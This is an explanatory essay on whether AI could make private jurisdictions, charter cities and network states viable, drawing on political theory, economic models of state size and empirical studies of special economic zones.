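# Could advanced AI make private jurisdictions and exit from states viable?

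## What counts as a private jurisdiction, and what does leaving a state mean?

A private jurisdiction is a territory where a private body, usually a company or a self-selected community, makes or administers some of the law that a state would normally make. Some, such as company-run economic zones, exist with a state's consent. Others, such as the "network states" that the investor Balaji Srinivasan proposes, are still mostly plans. Their supporters usually want exit, which means moving a person, company or community out of reach of some or all of a state's rules. Exit to a new territory has been expensive because the territory has to pay for courts, clinics and guards before it has many residents to share the cost. If AI could do much of that work, small places might be able to afford their own government, and companies and wealthy people might find it easier to escape taxes and regulation.

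### Sovereignty, jurisdiction and recognition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as "supreme authority within a territory". Authority means a right to command, which is more than the power to force people. Supremacy separates a state from a police chief or a company director. A company that runs a zone under an agreement with the host state (the recognized state whose land the zone is on) may have plenty of authority, but the host state still outranks it.

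In international law, jurisdiction is the legal authority of states to set and enforce rules. Ryngaert's *Jurisdiction* (2019) distinguishes between making rules, judging cases and enforcing the outcome. The settled grounds for making rules are territory and nationality, according to Chapter 8 of Gleider Hernández's *International Law*. So a state may make rules for everyone at home and for its citizens abroad, but it generally may not send police into another country to enforce them. Most of what people gain by exit comes from this gap between the rules a state can make and the rules it can enforce.

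Recognition is one state's acceptance of another as a legal person with rights and duties. The usual test of statehood comes from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty among American countries, which requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Under the treaty, a state exists whether or not others recognize it, but its freedom from outside interference does depend on recognition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The territory criterion is hard to meet because states now cover practically all the habitable land on earth, so anyone who wants to found a new one peacefully needs an existing state to give up territory.

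### Five degrees of exit

The mildest step toward leaving a state is to register a company elsewhere. If an entrepreneur living in Berlin incorporates in Singapore, Singapore's company law governs the company, but the entrepreneur is still subject to German criminal law and owes German tax on personal income. Germany may tax the company too if it is actually managed from Berlin. The company also has to follow the rules of every market it sells into. Ryngaert cites a case in which American airlines challenged the European Union's emissions trading scheme. The EU's court held that the scheme could cover foreign airlines whose planes land at or leave from EU airports, and that this did not infringe the sovereignty of other states.

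Moving to another country goes further. About 1.6 million US citizens live in Mexico, according to *Farewell to Westphalia* (Hope and Ludlow, 2025), a book on governance by blockchain (a shared digital ledger that no single party controls). They have swapped one state's everyday law for another's. Mexican criminal law applies to them in full, and under the Montevideo treaty foreigners may not claim more extensive rights than nationals. Most home countries largely stop taxing the foreign earnings of people who have really moved away, though some charge a tax on departure. The United States, however, taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American who wants to end that claim must also give up citizenship.

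A special economic zone is an area where a state applies different tax, customs or business rules, and someone who works in one may not have left the state at all. Shenzhen, the famous Chinese example, let foreign firms come in and hire Chinese workers when the rest of the country had quite different rules, but its administrators answered to the Chinese government throughout. National criminal law normally stays in force in such zones. The tax breaks mostly go to firms, and a worker's own income tax depends on the zone's terms and where the worker lives.

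A charter city is a new city that a host state allows to have its own rules and administration under a founding document. Someone who lives in one gets much more: different commercial law, a different regulator and perhaps different courts. The best-known attempt at something similar is Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán. But the entrepreneur Titus Gebel, who promotes such cities, expects in *Free Private Cities* (2023) that the host state will insist on keeping its criminal code, the human rights in its constitution, and control of defense and foreign policy. Residents also keep their old passports. An American in a charter city owes US tax just as an American in Mexico City does, and other countries keep taxing a resident who leaves until they accept that the person has moved.

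Only founding a new state would replace the criminal law, and declaring one is not enough. The founders of Liberland, a patch of riverbank between Croatia and Serbia, declared it a country in 2015. It has a flag and a president, but no settled population, and no member of the United Nations recognizes it. Until that changes, Croatian and Serbian police decide what happens there. Even a successful new state would not free its founders from tax or criminal laws that their home countries tie to citizenship, unless they renounced that citizenship.

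### What Romer, Gebel, Bell and Srinivasan propose

The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities as a remedy for poverty. In *Technologies, Rules, and Progress* (2010), he argued that poor countries suffer above all from bad rules and could copy better ones that already exist elsewhere. Changing the rules for a whole nation means persuading or coercing everybody. A new city on empty land avoids this, since only people who want its rules will move in. But whoever pays for the roads and the port has to trust that the rules will last for decades, and some governments cannot credibly promise that.

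This is why Romer wanted a foreign government involved. In an interview with the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, Romer described three roles. The "host" provides the land, the "source" provides the people, and the "guarantor" assures everyone that the charter will hold. One country can fill several roles, so Brazil could both host and guarantee a city for Haitians. Residents might have no vote at first, while the guarantor's voters hold the police and judges to account from abroad, much as British voters did in postwar Hong Kong. Romer answered the charge of colonialism by saying that every party must enter freely, and so ruled out Haiti as a host while foreign troops were stationed there.

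Devpolicy's *Why charter cities have failed* (2019) makes a more practical critique. If a successful city attracts more migrants than it admits, shantytowns may grow at its edge, and it is unclear whether the host country or a distant guarantor would police them.

Strictly, Romer's original charter city is not a private jurisdiction, because governments run it. The term "charter city" has since broadened. Romer seems to have later dropped the need for a guarantor, according to an essay in the online journal Cato Unbound, and the Charter Cities Institute's *Introduction to Charter Cities* (2022) requires only a new city with new rules and an administration largely autonomous from the host's existing institutions. Dropping the guarantor makes a charter city easier to start, but removes the party whose job was to stop the host from going back on the arrangement.

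In Gebel's "free private city", a for-profit company does the governing. Each resident signs a contract with this operator and pays a fixed fee, which Gebel puts at about $1,500 a year, for security, basic infrastructure, a legal framework and a way to settle disputes. There are no taxes and no parliament. The operator chooses whom to admit and cannot change a contract without that resident's consent. Outside arbitrators hear disputes between residents and the operator. Gebel relies on residents' freedom to leave to restrain an operator that ignores the arbitrators, and compares the operator to the captain of a cruise ship, who could act as a dictator at sea but has a business to protect. I doubt the comparison applies well to a family with a house, a job and a school in the city, who would find it much harder to leave than passengers whose cruise ends after two weeks.

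Tom W. Bell, a law professor at Chapman University, would give residents more of a say. His column *Want to Own a City?* (FEE, 2013) describes a city that issues shares like a company. Founding investors hold most of the shares at the start, and residents earn voting shares over time, for example one for each year they live there. Every person also gets one vote against any law or order, whether or not they own shares. In an article that Chapman University summarized in 2015, Bell calls this combination "double democracy", in which owners choose the directors and residents can veto officials and laws. Private government already exists at this scale. Co-op City in the Bronx houses more than 50,000 people in a cooperative with its own stores, offices and parks, although New York's criminal law still applies there.

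Srinivasan's online book The Network State starts with a community that has no land, under the slogan "cloud first, land last — but not land never". A founder gathers people online around a moral conviction (a "startup society") and organizes them to act together (a "network union"). Members then pool money to buy apartments, houses and eventually towns in many countries, and link them into a "network archipelago". The community publishes a count of its members, income and property on a blockchain, which is meant to show that it is big enough to take seriously. It becomes a network state only when at least one existing government grants it diplomatic recognition.

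Until then, its powers to punish are modest. In The Network State's *On Network States*, Srinivasan suggests freezing an offender's deposit and locking the community's doors to them, and leaves physical crime to the surrounding society "for a long time". An archipelago is therefore a set of properties, each subject to the laws of the country it stands in.

### The case against becoming a state

Jarrad Hope and the philosopher Peter Ludlow share Srinivasan's enthusiasm for blockchains but reject most of his other ideas. They argue that a blockchain community needs no revered founder, territory or national identity, and they consider national identity dangerous. They ask the reader to imagine a United States that has given up all its land but kept its wealth, its leased military bases and its consulates, and they think the Americans in Mexico would not notice the change. On recognition, they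 argue that governments already do business with companies and charities, which are not states, and that governments would also deal with a blockchain community that had workers or investment to offer.

A community can do a lot for its members without a seat at the United Nations. It could bargain for cheaper medicine, or negotiate an economic zone for its members' factories. But the landless America in the thought experiment keeps the wealth and the army that a territorial state built up, and acquiring those is the hard part. Its citizens in Mexico also still live under Mexican law. A landless community gives its members a second set of rules on top of the local ones, which is a much weaker kind of exit than the word "post-state" suggests.

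Leaving the community may also be difficult. Hope and Ludlow admit that a member's savings might be held in a token that is worthless outside it, or in a contract that the community controls. Ludlow was more pessimistic in 2001, expecting governments to eliminate online states before long. Ryngaert, by contrast, points out that law was tied to the person or the community before it was tied to territory, and thinks private and often virtual communities could come to rival the state during this century.

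### What AI might add, and what "viable" means

AI might supply services, labor and security that a small jurisdiction lacks. The services include schooling, medical advice, permits and settling disputes. AI could also do the work of accountants, programmers and carers who do not live there yet, and help guard the place and its computers. Srinivasan expects robots and drones to take over a growing share of police work.

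Small size is a handicap for a private jurisdiction because basic services need a minimum number of residents. In *The Cold Start Problem of New Cities & States*, Pueyo roughly estimates that a school needs a few hundred residents, a clinic a few thousand, and a hospital at least several tens of thousands. Pueyo predicts that AI teaching and humanoid robot carers will reduce the number of residents a school needs.

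Gebel's numbers allow a rough calculation of what is at stake. Let *F* be the fixed cost of government, the part that does not depend on how many people it serves. Let *p* be the yearly fee and *c* the extra cost of serving one more resident. Fees then cover costs at

*N* = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

residents. Gebel expects the fee system to turn profitable at around 10,000 people. With a fee of $1,500, that implies a fixed cost of at most $15 million a year. If AI halved *F* and nothing else changed, 5,000 residents would be enough. Gebel shows no accounts behind these figures, and expects much of an operator's income to come from land deals anyway, so this only illustrates the mechanism.

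AI agents are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. As of December 2026, they work alone or in large teams, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are less dependable on open-ended work, where the quality of the result is harder to check. Even much better agents would mainly help a community meet one Montevideo criterion, government. They would not give it land or make another state recognize it.

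A private jurisdiction is viable if it can last without subsidy and without the host state's continuing favor. A city that depends on its founder's fortune fails this test, as does one that would close if the next president disliked it. Revocation risk is the chance that the host state withdraws or narrows the autonomy it granted, and Gebel takes it seriously. The proposed defenses are investment-protection and arbitration clauses, which could make revocation very expensive for the host state, and the residents' ability to leave quickly. The clauses might well deter a government. The residents' departure would also hurt the government, but it would end the city.

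Most projects claim much less than viability in this sense. Gebel thinks full independence is unlikely and plans for a contract with the host state. In the "pop-up cities" that Pueyo describes, remote workers gather in off-season resorts for a few months and then disperse. Srinivasan's Network School, which opened in 2024, occupies a hotel in Malaysia, 45 minutes from Singapore. Most guests come for a limited stay, and all of them are subject to Malaysian law.

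## Why do states persist, and which of the reasons could AI weaken?

States break up fairly often. More than 140 of the 193 that existed in 2009 had gained sovereignty since 1900 (Radax, *The Number And Size Of Nations Revisited*, 2009). But the replacement is nearly always another state, with its own taxes, police and borders. Economists tend to explain this by cost, since courts and armies are cheaper per person when more people share them. Historians of the state put more weight on force, because whoever controls the most violence in a territory can remove rivals and make everyone pay. AI could plausibly weaken the cost advantage, but it seems much less likely to weaken the advantage in force, because states can buy AI too.

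### Leaving and complaining

The economic case for exit starts with Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Public goods, such as street lighting, benefit everyone nearby whether or not they pay. People therefore have a reason to understate how much they want these goods and let others pay, so a government can't easily find out how much to provide. Tiebout thought local governments could avoid this problem because people reveal what they are willing to pay for by choosing where to live. A family that cares about schools moves to a suburb that spends heavily on them, and a golfer picks a town with a municipal course. In his account, city managers whose taxes run well above those of similar towns lose their jobs.

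Tiebout's model makes seven assumptions. People move freely to the community that suits them best. They know what each community charges and provides. They have many communities to choose from. They all live on dividends, so jobs don't limit where they can live. No community's services help or harm its neighbors. Each community has an ideal size at which its services cost least per resident, because some resource, such as the length of its beach, is fixed. Communities below that size recruit residents, while those above it try to shed them.

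AI might bring two of these assumptions closer to reality. An AI agent could compare taxes, permits and schools in hundreds of places for a family. This may matter less than it seems, because competition needs only some people to shop around. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* presents evidence from a survey of over 500 households that a class of well-informed movers may already be enough. The dividend assumption matters more. Remote work has already loosened the tie between job and home for some people. If AI shifted income from wages to the ownership of capital, more people could live wherever they liked, though mostly those who own a lot of capital.

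AI does little to reduce the other obstacles to moving, such as leaving friends and relatives, learning a language and, between countries, getting a visa. Tiebout accepted that the harder it is to move, the worse the fit between residents and their governments. His theory also covers only towns inside one country. A household that leaves Chicago for a suburb keeps its citizenship and the protection of the same army, and Tiebout deliberately left out national spending. The state or the FBI has to handle even some policing, because poor law enforcement in one town harms the towns around it. Supporters of private jurisdictions want to extend this competition to lawmaking, but Tiebout's towns all share one national legal system.

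People can also stay and try to change a state through protest, voting and organizing, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice time to work. But exit can weaken voice. When trucks began to compete with Nigeria's railways, the customers who might have complained loudest switched to trucks, and the railways, which could count on public money, kept running badly. States can survive exit in the same way. Hirschman observed that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into voluntary exile. So even if AI made leaving much easier, the government that people left behind might become more secure.

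### Why protection tends toward monopoly

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a society without a state, where people buy protection as they buy insurance. Eventually the clients of two protection agencies quarrel, and the agencies disagree about who is right. If they fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins close to its own base, people sign up with whichever agency is stronger where they live. If the two are evenly matched, they agree to obey a common court to avoid constant fighting. In each case, one system of enforcement comes to dominate each territory without anyone having planned it. Nozick argues that the dominant agency may then forbid outsiders to enforce their rights by methods it considers unreliable, as long as it compensates them by protecting them too, and that it thereby becomes a minimal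 state.

This happens because the value of protection, unlike that of a washing machine, depends on what other people have bought. A second-rate protection agency is worth little to a customer whose opponent has hired a better one.

Nozick's story is a thought experiment about how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly studied how European states did arise and found that they resembled protection rackets. Rulers used violence to fight rivals abroad, remove rivals at home, protect their supporters and collect the money to pay for it. These activities reinforced each other. A lord who went to war needed taxes, and he needed officials and police to collect them. The same officials and police helped him subdue other lords, which made the next war easier to pay for. Tilly also cites the economic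 historian Frederic Lane, who thought that violence gets cheaper with scale and that competition between its suppliers raises costs rather than lowering them. In Lane's model, a prince who can hold off enemies and control his subjects for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million in taxes, keeps the 25 million difference as tribute.

Private jurisdictions were once common in Europe, and kings deliberately got rid of them. Great lords had their own troops and fortresses, and rulers governed through these lords because they couldn't afford enough officials. In England, the Tudors broke up the lords' armed bands and razed the lords' castles. Louis XIII did much the same in France from the 1620s. Although the lords were useful, any of them might join a rebellion. A modern government could see a rich, well-guarded zone as a similar threat, even if it found the zone useful.

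Tilly adds that ordinary people who resisted hard enough won concessions, including courts of appeal and representative assemblies. They had leverage partly because rulers needed their taxes and service. AI that replaced both would weaken that leverage, a worry that researchers discuss under the name "gradual disempowerment".

The economist Mancur Olson argues in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that large populations got their governments from "stationary bandits", because they were too large to keep order by voluntary agreement. Hunter-gatherer bands of 50 or 100 people usually keep order by consent, since each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit. In a society of a million, each person who helps to keep order bears the whole burden of that effort but gets only about a millionth of the gain. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on. A bandit who settles down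 does better by taking a regular share, which leaves people a reason to work. He also pays for order, because order increases what he can collect. Olson's example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed heavily but suppressed other bandits. Most of the population seem to have preferred him to those bandits.

AI might ease Olson's problem a little. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) suggests that AI agents could gather information, negotiate and enforce bargains that are now too much trouble to make. That would help a few thousand residents write and administer a shared contract. But someone who refuses to pay for a street patrol still benefits from safer streets, however easy the negotiation was. A private city solves this by shutting out people who don't pay, which it can do only while the host state lets it control who enters.

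Olson also answers the claim that a city's owner will look after it as a business. His paper opens with an Italian villager who thought monarchy the best government because a king owns the country and will fix its problems, as a homeowner fixes the wiring. Gebel's case for a profit-seeking operator is quite similar. Olson grants that the king will maintain what he owns, but points out that an owner of everything can also charge a monopoly rent on everything. A city operator could do the same to residents who have settled there.

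For private jurisdictions, the most useful part of Olson's theory is its account of how a ruler's time horizon affects the safety of property. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield that year. Suppose a zone contains $300 million of buildings and equipment and brings the host government $10 million a year. Ignoring interest, the government gains more from the yearly payments than from seizing the zone only if it expects to last more than thirty years. AI does nothing to lengthen a ruler's time horizon. An autocrat can promise not to seize the zone, but no independent judge can enforce the promise. Olson thinks property is safest in secure democracies, where politicians' terms are short but courts and contracts outlast them. This is a problem for charter cities, because their promoters mostly have in mind countries where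 investors don't trust the courts.

### Sharing the cost of government

Force explains why somebody rules, but not how large a state should be. A larger population spreads the fixed cost of government over more people, and *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) reports that governments tend to take up a larger share of the economy in smaller countries. But everyone in a country has to live under the same laws, foreign policy and official language, and as a country expands, it usually takes in more people who dislike them.

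Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore turned this trade-off into a model in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). People live evenly spread along a line of length 1. Each country is a stretch of the line with its government in the middle, and distance from the government stands for both geography and difference of opinion. A citizen *i* at distance *l*ᵢ from the government has utility

*U*ᵢ = *g*(1 − *a* *l*ᵢ) + *y* − *t*ᵢ

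where *y* is income and *t*ᵢ is tax. The value of the government to someone right next to it is *g*, and *a* sets how quickly that value falls with distance. So each unit of distance costs a citizen *g* times *a*. Each government costs *k*, however many people it serves.

If there are *N* equal countries, each has length 1/*N*. The farthest citizens live 1/(2*N*) from their government, and the average citizen lives 1/(4*N*) away. The total cost of governments and distance is then

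*C*(*N*) = *kN* + *ga*/(4*N*)

Adding countries raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where *k* = *ga*/(4*N*²), which gives

*N*\* = √(*ga*/4*k*)

Radax's restatement of the model gives the same formula. With *ga* = 400 and *k* = 1, the best number of countries is 10. The number varies inversely with the square root of *k*, so if AI halved *k*, it would rise only to about 14, and if AI cut *k* to a quarter, it would rise to 20. As *k* approaches zero, the number grows without limit. Tiebout had earlier reached a similar result in a version of his theory without fixed costs, where each person could be a separate municipality, and dismissed it as unrealistic.

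Voters in the model choose more countries than is efficient, √(*ga*/2*k*), which is 14 instead of 10 in the example. Everyone in a country pays the same tax, so people far from the government get less for their money and would like one nearer to them. According to the abstract of the 1995 version of *On the Number and Size of Nations*, too many countries form unless there is a suitable scheme of redistribution. When Radax spread people unevenly along the line and computed the outcomes, the pattern in the original paper was the exception.

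The model leaves out several things that matter a lot here. In the model, nobody can move, so borders shift instead, in tiny steps, although real border changes are rare and expensive. Neighbours always agree, so there are no scattered minorities. That excludes Srinivasan's network state, whose members share opinions but live thousands of miles apart. Governments also don't try to attract people. A reviewer of Alesina and Spolaore's later book for the Independent Institute, a Californian think tank, objects that smaller countries and freer trade make governments compete for citizens and capital, which gives them a reason to improve their laws.

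In the theory, a small country that is open to trade loses little by having a small home market, because it can sell to the whole world. Spolaore reports that size matters more for incomes and growth in countries that are less open. Free trade may therefore have done more for small states than any office technology. A private jurisdiction cannot secure free trade alone, because other governments decide whether to let its goods in.

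The basic model has no wars. In *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (2000), Alesina and Spolaore added a probability *p* that people from different countries come into conflict, with resources *e* at stake for each person. The number of countries that voters settle on becomes

*N* = √((*g* − *pe*)/2*K*)

Here *K* is the cost of a government without its army, and *g* alone is the cost of a unit of distance. A more dangerous world has fewer and larger countries, partly because the cost of defense per person falls with size. If *g* = 400 and *K* = 1, there are 14 countries with no risk of conflict (*pe* = 0) and 10 with *pe* = 200. If AI cut *K* to a quarter but also raised *pe* from zero to 300, there would still be 14, because the greater danger of being small would offset the cheaper administration. The model leaves out alliances, which let small countries shelter behind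 large ones. A zone inside a peaceful host state has similar protection from foreign armies, but not from the host.

### *The Sovereign Individual* and what happened next

The best-known prediction that technology would undo the state is *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the investor James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*. They start, much as Lane does, from what people can gain by violence. They argue that gunpowder favored large armies and so large states, and that industrial factories were easy to find and tax. Computers would reverse this by letting people earn their living online and keep their wealth in encrypted digital money that no government could seize. Governments would then have to treat the rich as customers and charge them competitive fees. Tax revenue would shrink, welfare states would fail, and many nations would split into smaller jurisdictions.

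Some of this looks prescient. Bitcoin appeared in 2009, many professionals now work for employers in other countries, and dozens of governments offer them special visas. Davidson and Rees-Mogg also expected an angry nationalist reaction from people who could not leave. But the central prediction has failed so far. Taxes are still about a third of national output in the average rich country, roughly the same as in the late 1990s. More than 100 jurisdictions now automatically share information on foreigners' bank accounts with each other, which has made it harder to hide money abroad. Few new states have appeared. East Timor, Montenegro and South Sudan became independent after referendums, and none of them began as a refuge for mobile wealth.

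Davidson and Rees-Mogg were right that encryption can hide a key, but wealthy people still have homes, passports and families, and companies still need customers and bank accounts, all of which some state can reach. The history behind their argument is also shaky. Tilly had already criticized a similar claim by the economist Richard Bean, that better cannon produced larger states in the fifteenth century. Siege artillery became effective too late to explain the change, and engineers soon designed forts that could withstand it. Tax offices have responded similarly to digital money by tracing payments with help from software companies.

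The internet did not weaken states as predicted, but AI still could, because it can do the work of a government as well as move money. However, AI can also do the work of tax inspectors, which could help states collect taxes.

### Stronger states, weaker states

Bullock and colleagues take both possibilities seriously. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In this view, a free society needs a state strong enough to keep order and a population strong enough to restrain it. A state that grows too powerful becomes a "despotic Leviathan", while one too weak to provide services or protect rights becomes an "absent Leviathan". Bullock and colleagues ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect this balance. They define AGI as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks.

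AI could lead to despotism by making monitoring cheaper. A government can only regulate what it can measure, and until now it has had to ignore most activity because monitoring it is too expensive. AI could analyze camera footage and payments as they happen, and a state might then enforce every minor rule. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. American police mostly tolerate this from human drivers, but when software did it, regulators could see every instance, and Tesla had to issue a recall in 2022.

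The same technology could weaken the state by helping people hide from it. AI could design complicated financial structures or invent false identities, and billions of AI agents might generate more activity than officials can follow. Organizations that run on large numbers of AI agents might also outperform public agencies, and people might then see no reason to obey a government that does less for them.

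Bullock and colleagues don't estimate which is more likely, and their evidence is mostly examples, one of which bears directly on exit. American tax authorities audit many low-income families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for old software to check. More capable AI could also check the complicated returns of rich people. They are the people best able to pay for exit, and their affairs have been the most expensive to inspect, so they have the most to lose if inspection becomes cheap. But they can also afford the best AI advice, so a state could quite easily become despotic toward people on ordinary wages and absent toward the very rich.

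### An illustrative zone

The theories above suggest what a private jurisdiction has to pay for. The numbers here are illustrative and not from a real zone. Suppose 5,000 people live in a zone, and each is $8,000 a year better off than under the host state's ordinary rules, before paying for the zone. Their total gain is $40 million a year. Government has a fixed cost of $20 million a year, and services such as clinics and schools cost another $10 million, or $2,000 per resident. Security costs $5 million, and the zone loses $5 million because some foreign markets treat its companies worse. There is also a 5% chance each year that the host state revokes the zone's status and $300 million of capital is lost, an expected loss of $15 million a year.

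| $ million a year | Without AI | AI halves three costs | AI, with 10% revocation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' gain | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fixed cost of government | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Services per resident | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Security | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Lost market access | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected loss from revocation | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total cost | 55 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Balance | −15 | +2.5 | −12.5 |

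Without AI, the zone fails. If AI halves the first three costs, the total drops to $37.5 million and the zone narrowly passes. If the yearly risk of revocation then doubles to 10%, the zone fails again. Whether AI can halve the cost of clinics or guards is an empirical question, but even if it can, the zone passes only if the revocation risk is no more than about 5.8% a year.

A binding guarantee against revocation would save nearly as much as the AI, $15 million a year against $17.5 million from halving the three costs, and would let the zone break even without AI. Romer wanted a guarantor country for roughly this purpose. The yearly figures also understate the risk of revocation, because it accumulates. At 5% a year, a zone has about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years, and at 10% the chance is about 12%.

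AI reduces the number of residents the zone needs to break even from 7,500 to about 4,600, assuming that only the cost of services grows with the population. But a bigger zone would probably have more capital at stake, and a more successful one might tempt the host more.

### When the host state has AI too

AI also cuts costs for the states that private jurisdictions compete with, and how much this matters depends on the kind of cost. An equal percentage cut in fixed costs saves more per person in a small jurisdiction, because fewer people share those costs. If the same $20 million of basic institutions served a country of 10 million people, they would cost $2 per person, compared with $4,000 in the zone. Halving the cost for both would save the country $1 per person and the zone $2,000. This is why a fall in the fixed cost *k* for every government still produces more and smaller countries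 in Alesina and Spolaore's model.

Cheaper security would not help a zone much against a host state that can buy it at the same price and has a hundred times as much to spend, because only relative strength counts in a conflict. Alesina and Spolaore model this by assuming that each side's share of whatever is in dispute equals its share of the two sides' total defense spending. If a zone spends $5 million on security and its host spends $500 million, the zone gets about 1%, and that share stays the same if AI doubles what every dollar buys for both of them. Even if only the zone had the AI, it would get about 2%. Real fights don't follow such a neat formula, and a zone's best protection may be that attacking it would frighten off investors.

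The residents' gain is also relative, since the $8,000 in the example measures how much better life is in the zone than outside it. If the host used AI to issue permits in a day, shorten its court queues and improve its clinics, that gap would narrow. In the version where AI has halved the zone's costs, the zone breaks even when each resident gains $7,500. An improvement in the host's services worth a little over $500 a year to each resident would push the zone below break-even, without any revocation or threat.

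Governments may be slow to make such improvements. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study of software that a tax department used to find fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies it flagged did not exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the results and often followed up late. A new zone has no old procedures to replace, so it might stay ahead for some years. But its roads, port and power supply take decades to pay for, and the host can buy the same software at any time before then.

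## How have economic zones, charter cities and network-state projects fared?

Special economic zones are the most common way for a government to give a small area its own rules. Many attract investment, especially in poor countries, but in the largest comparison the average zone grew no faster than the country around it. States created the famous successes, Shenzhen and Dubai. Private attempts at greater independence have mostly stalled before they had anyone to govern, because they lacked permission, land or willing residents. AI that made administration cheaper would not have solved those problems.

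### Thousands of zones, ordinary growth

UNCTAD's *Special Economic Zones*, a 2019 survey by the United Nations' trade and development body, counted nearly 5,400 zones in 147 economies. There were 79 in 1975. *Special Economic Zones and How to Tax Them* (Aliu, Mansour and Waerzeggers, 2026), a guide from the International Monetary Fund, puts the current number above 6,000. These totals are rough, because countries use the word "zone" for different things.

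About 44% of zones are privately owned and managed, according to Aliu and colleagues, but far fewer are private jurisdictions. A zone company typically builds the roads, leases out plots and runs shared services, while the government approves and regulates the zone. UNCTAD calls zones "necessarily a public initiative" because their rules depart from national ones. Charter cities are so rare that Aliu and colleagues count them together with urban renewal schemes, and the two make up about 5% of zones.

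A government can start a zone cheaply by connecting a site to the road and power networks, leaving the rest to a developer and letting tenants repay the cost. Much of the expense is tax the government forgoes, which UNCTAD says rarely worries the officials who plan a zone. But a zone can exist in law and still be empty. UNCTAD found many cases, mostly in countries that adopted zones late, where the land stayed undeveloped for decades.

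Few zones publish reliable figures on jobs or exports, so Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019), in *Towards economically dynamic Special Economic Zones in emerging countries*, measured economic activity by the light that zones give off at night. They drew a circle around each of 346 zones in 22 mostly developing countries and used satellite data to compare the brightness inside it in 2007 and 2012. Where they could check, brighter zones had more firms and workers.

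Across the 346 zones, light grew by an average of 14.7% over the five years, but the median was only 2.8%, so a minority of fast-growing zones pulled up the average. On a scale where 1 means growing at the same pace as the whole country, the average zone scored 0.98. Only 65 zones clearly outpaced their country.

Frick and colleagues then estimated how growth varied with each feature of a zone, holding other features constant. Large zones and zones near the country's biggest city grew faster. Older zones grew more slowly, and high-tech zones probably did too. Several things that promoters consider important made no detectable difference, including a single office for all permits, an independent regulator and the rule of law in the host country. Private management also made no detectable difference. In the fullest version of their model, privately run zones grew about 3 percentage points less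 than public ones over the five years, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 7.5 points, so a moderate advantage for either kind of operator is still possible.

These results are relevant to AI because it could supply quick permits and attentive regulators cheaply. But they are correlations, and a permit office that exists on paper may not work in practice. Night-light data also don't show when a factory switches from shirts to electronics without growing. The study left out zones smaller than 50 hectares, and only one zone in the sample specialized in services, whereas network-state projects mostly aim to attract software firms and remote workers. Aliu and colleagues, who reviewed a wider range of studies, still regard streamlined procedures and independent regulators as essential.

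The two works agree more closely on taxes, which matter to any jurisdiction that hopes to attract companies by taxing them less than its neighbors do. Aliu and colleagues conclude that tax breaks rarely decide where companies invest. Intel paid less tax by building its plant in a Costa Rican free zone, but the country's political stability, credible legal institutions and educated workers mattered more to its decision. In the night-lights study, corporate tax exemptions were associated with faster growth only in countries where income per person was above about $5,100, and with slower growth in countries below that level.

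### Larger gains in China

Studies of China find bigger effects. China opened its zones in waves, so *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (Wang, 2013) could compare cities that received a zone early with cities that received one later. For example, if foreign investment per person rose by $30 in the early cities and by $10 in cities without a zone yet, the estimated effect of the zones would be $20 per person.

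*Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (Wang 2019), a later summary of this research, reported that a city's own zones raised foreign investment per person by 112% on average, while zones in neighboring cities drew away 33%. The zones also added 1.6 percentage points to productivity growth. An earlier version in *Essays on incentives and Chinese economic reform* (Wang 2010) put the gains at 58% and 0.6 points, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

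Governments tend to put zones where they are likely to succeed, which makes zones look more effective than they are. The first Chinese cities to get them had better highways, ports and telephone networks than the later ones. Wang's method cancels out advantages that stay constant, but some of these cities might have pulled ahead anyway once China opened to trade. In *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities*, Alder, Shao and Zilibotti tried to address this by separately examining inland provinces, where officials chose the host cities by administrative criteria. Across 276 cities from 1988 to 2010, having a national-level zone was associated with about 20% higher GDP, and the inland provinces showed the same pattern. Cities with zones grew faster until they reached this higher level, then grew at about the same rate as other cities.

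The most detailed study is *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies* (Lu, Wang and Zhu, 2019). It matched records of more than three million firms to the boundaries of zones that China founded between 2005 and 2008, and compared villages inside the zones with those outside. After two years, the zone areas had 58% more capital, 35% more employment and 49% more output. Most of the gain came from new firms rather than the growth of existing ones. Lu and colleagues estimated the benefits at $22.6 billion over three years, compared with $7 billion in lost taxes.

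Two years is a short time to judge a zone, and some of the new firms might otherwise have opened elsewhere in China. The main cost in the calculation is the lost tax. However, city governments created most of these zones on rural land they had expropriated at below-market prices, whereas a private developer has to pay what the owners ask.

Wang attributes the gains largely to better institutions. Investors in the early zones got property rights and financing that the rest of China lacked, and the same program would achieve less in a country where both were already good. Later zones also achieved less than the early ones, because firms could choose among many similar places. Private jurisdictions would face the same problem if AI made them cheap to start, since they would compete for the same companies and residents.

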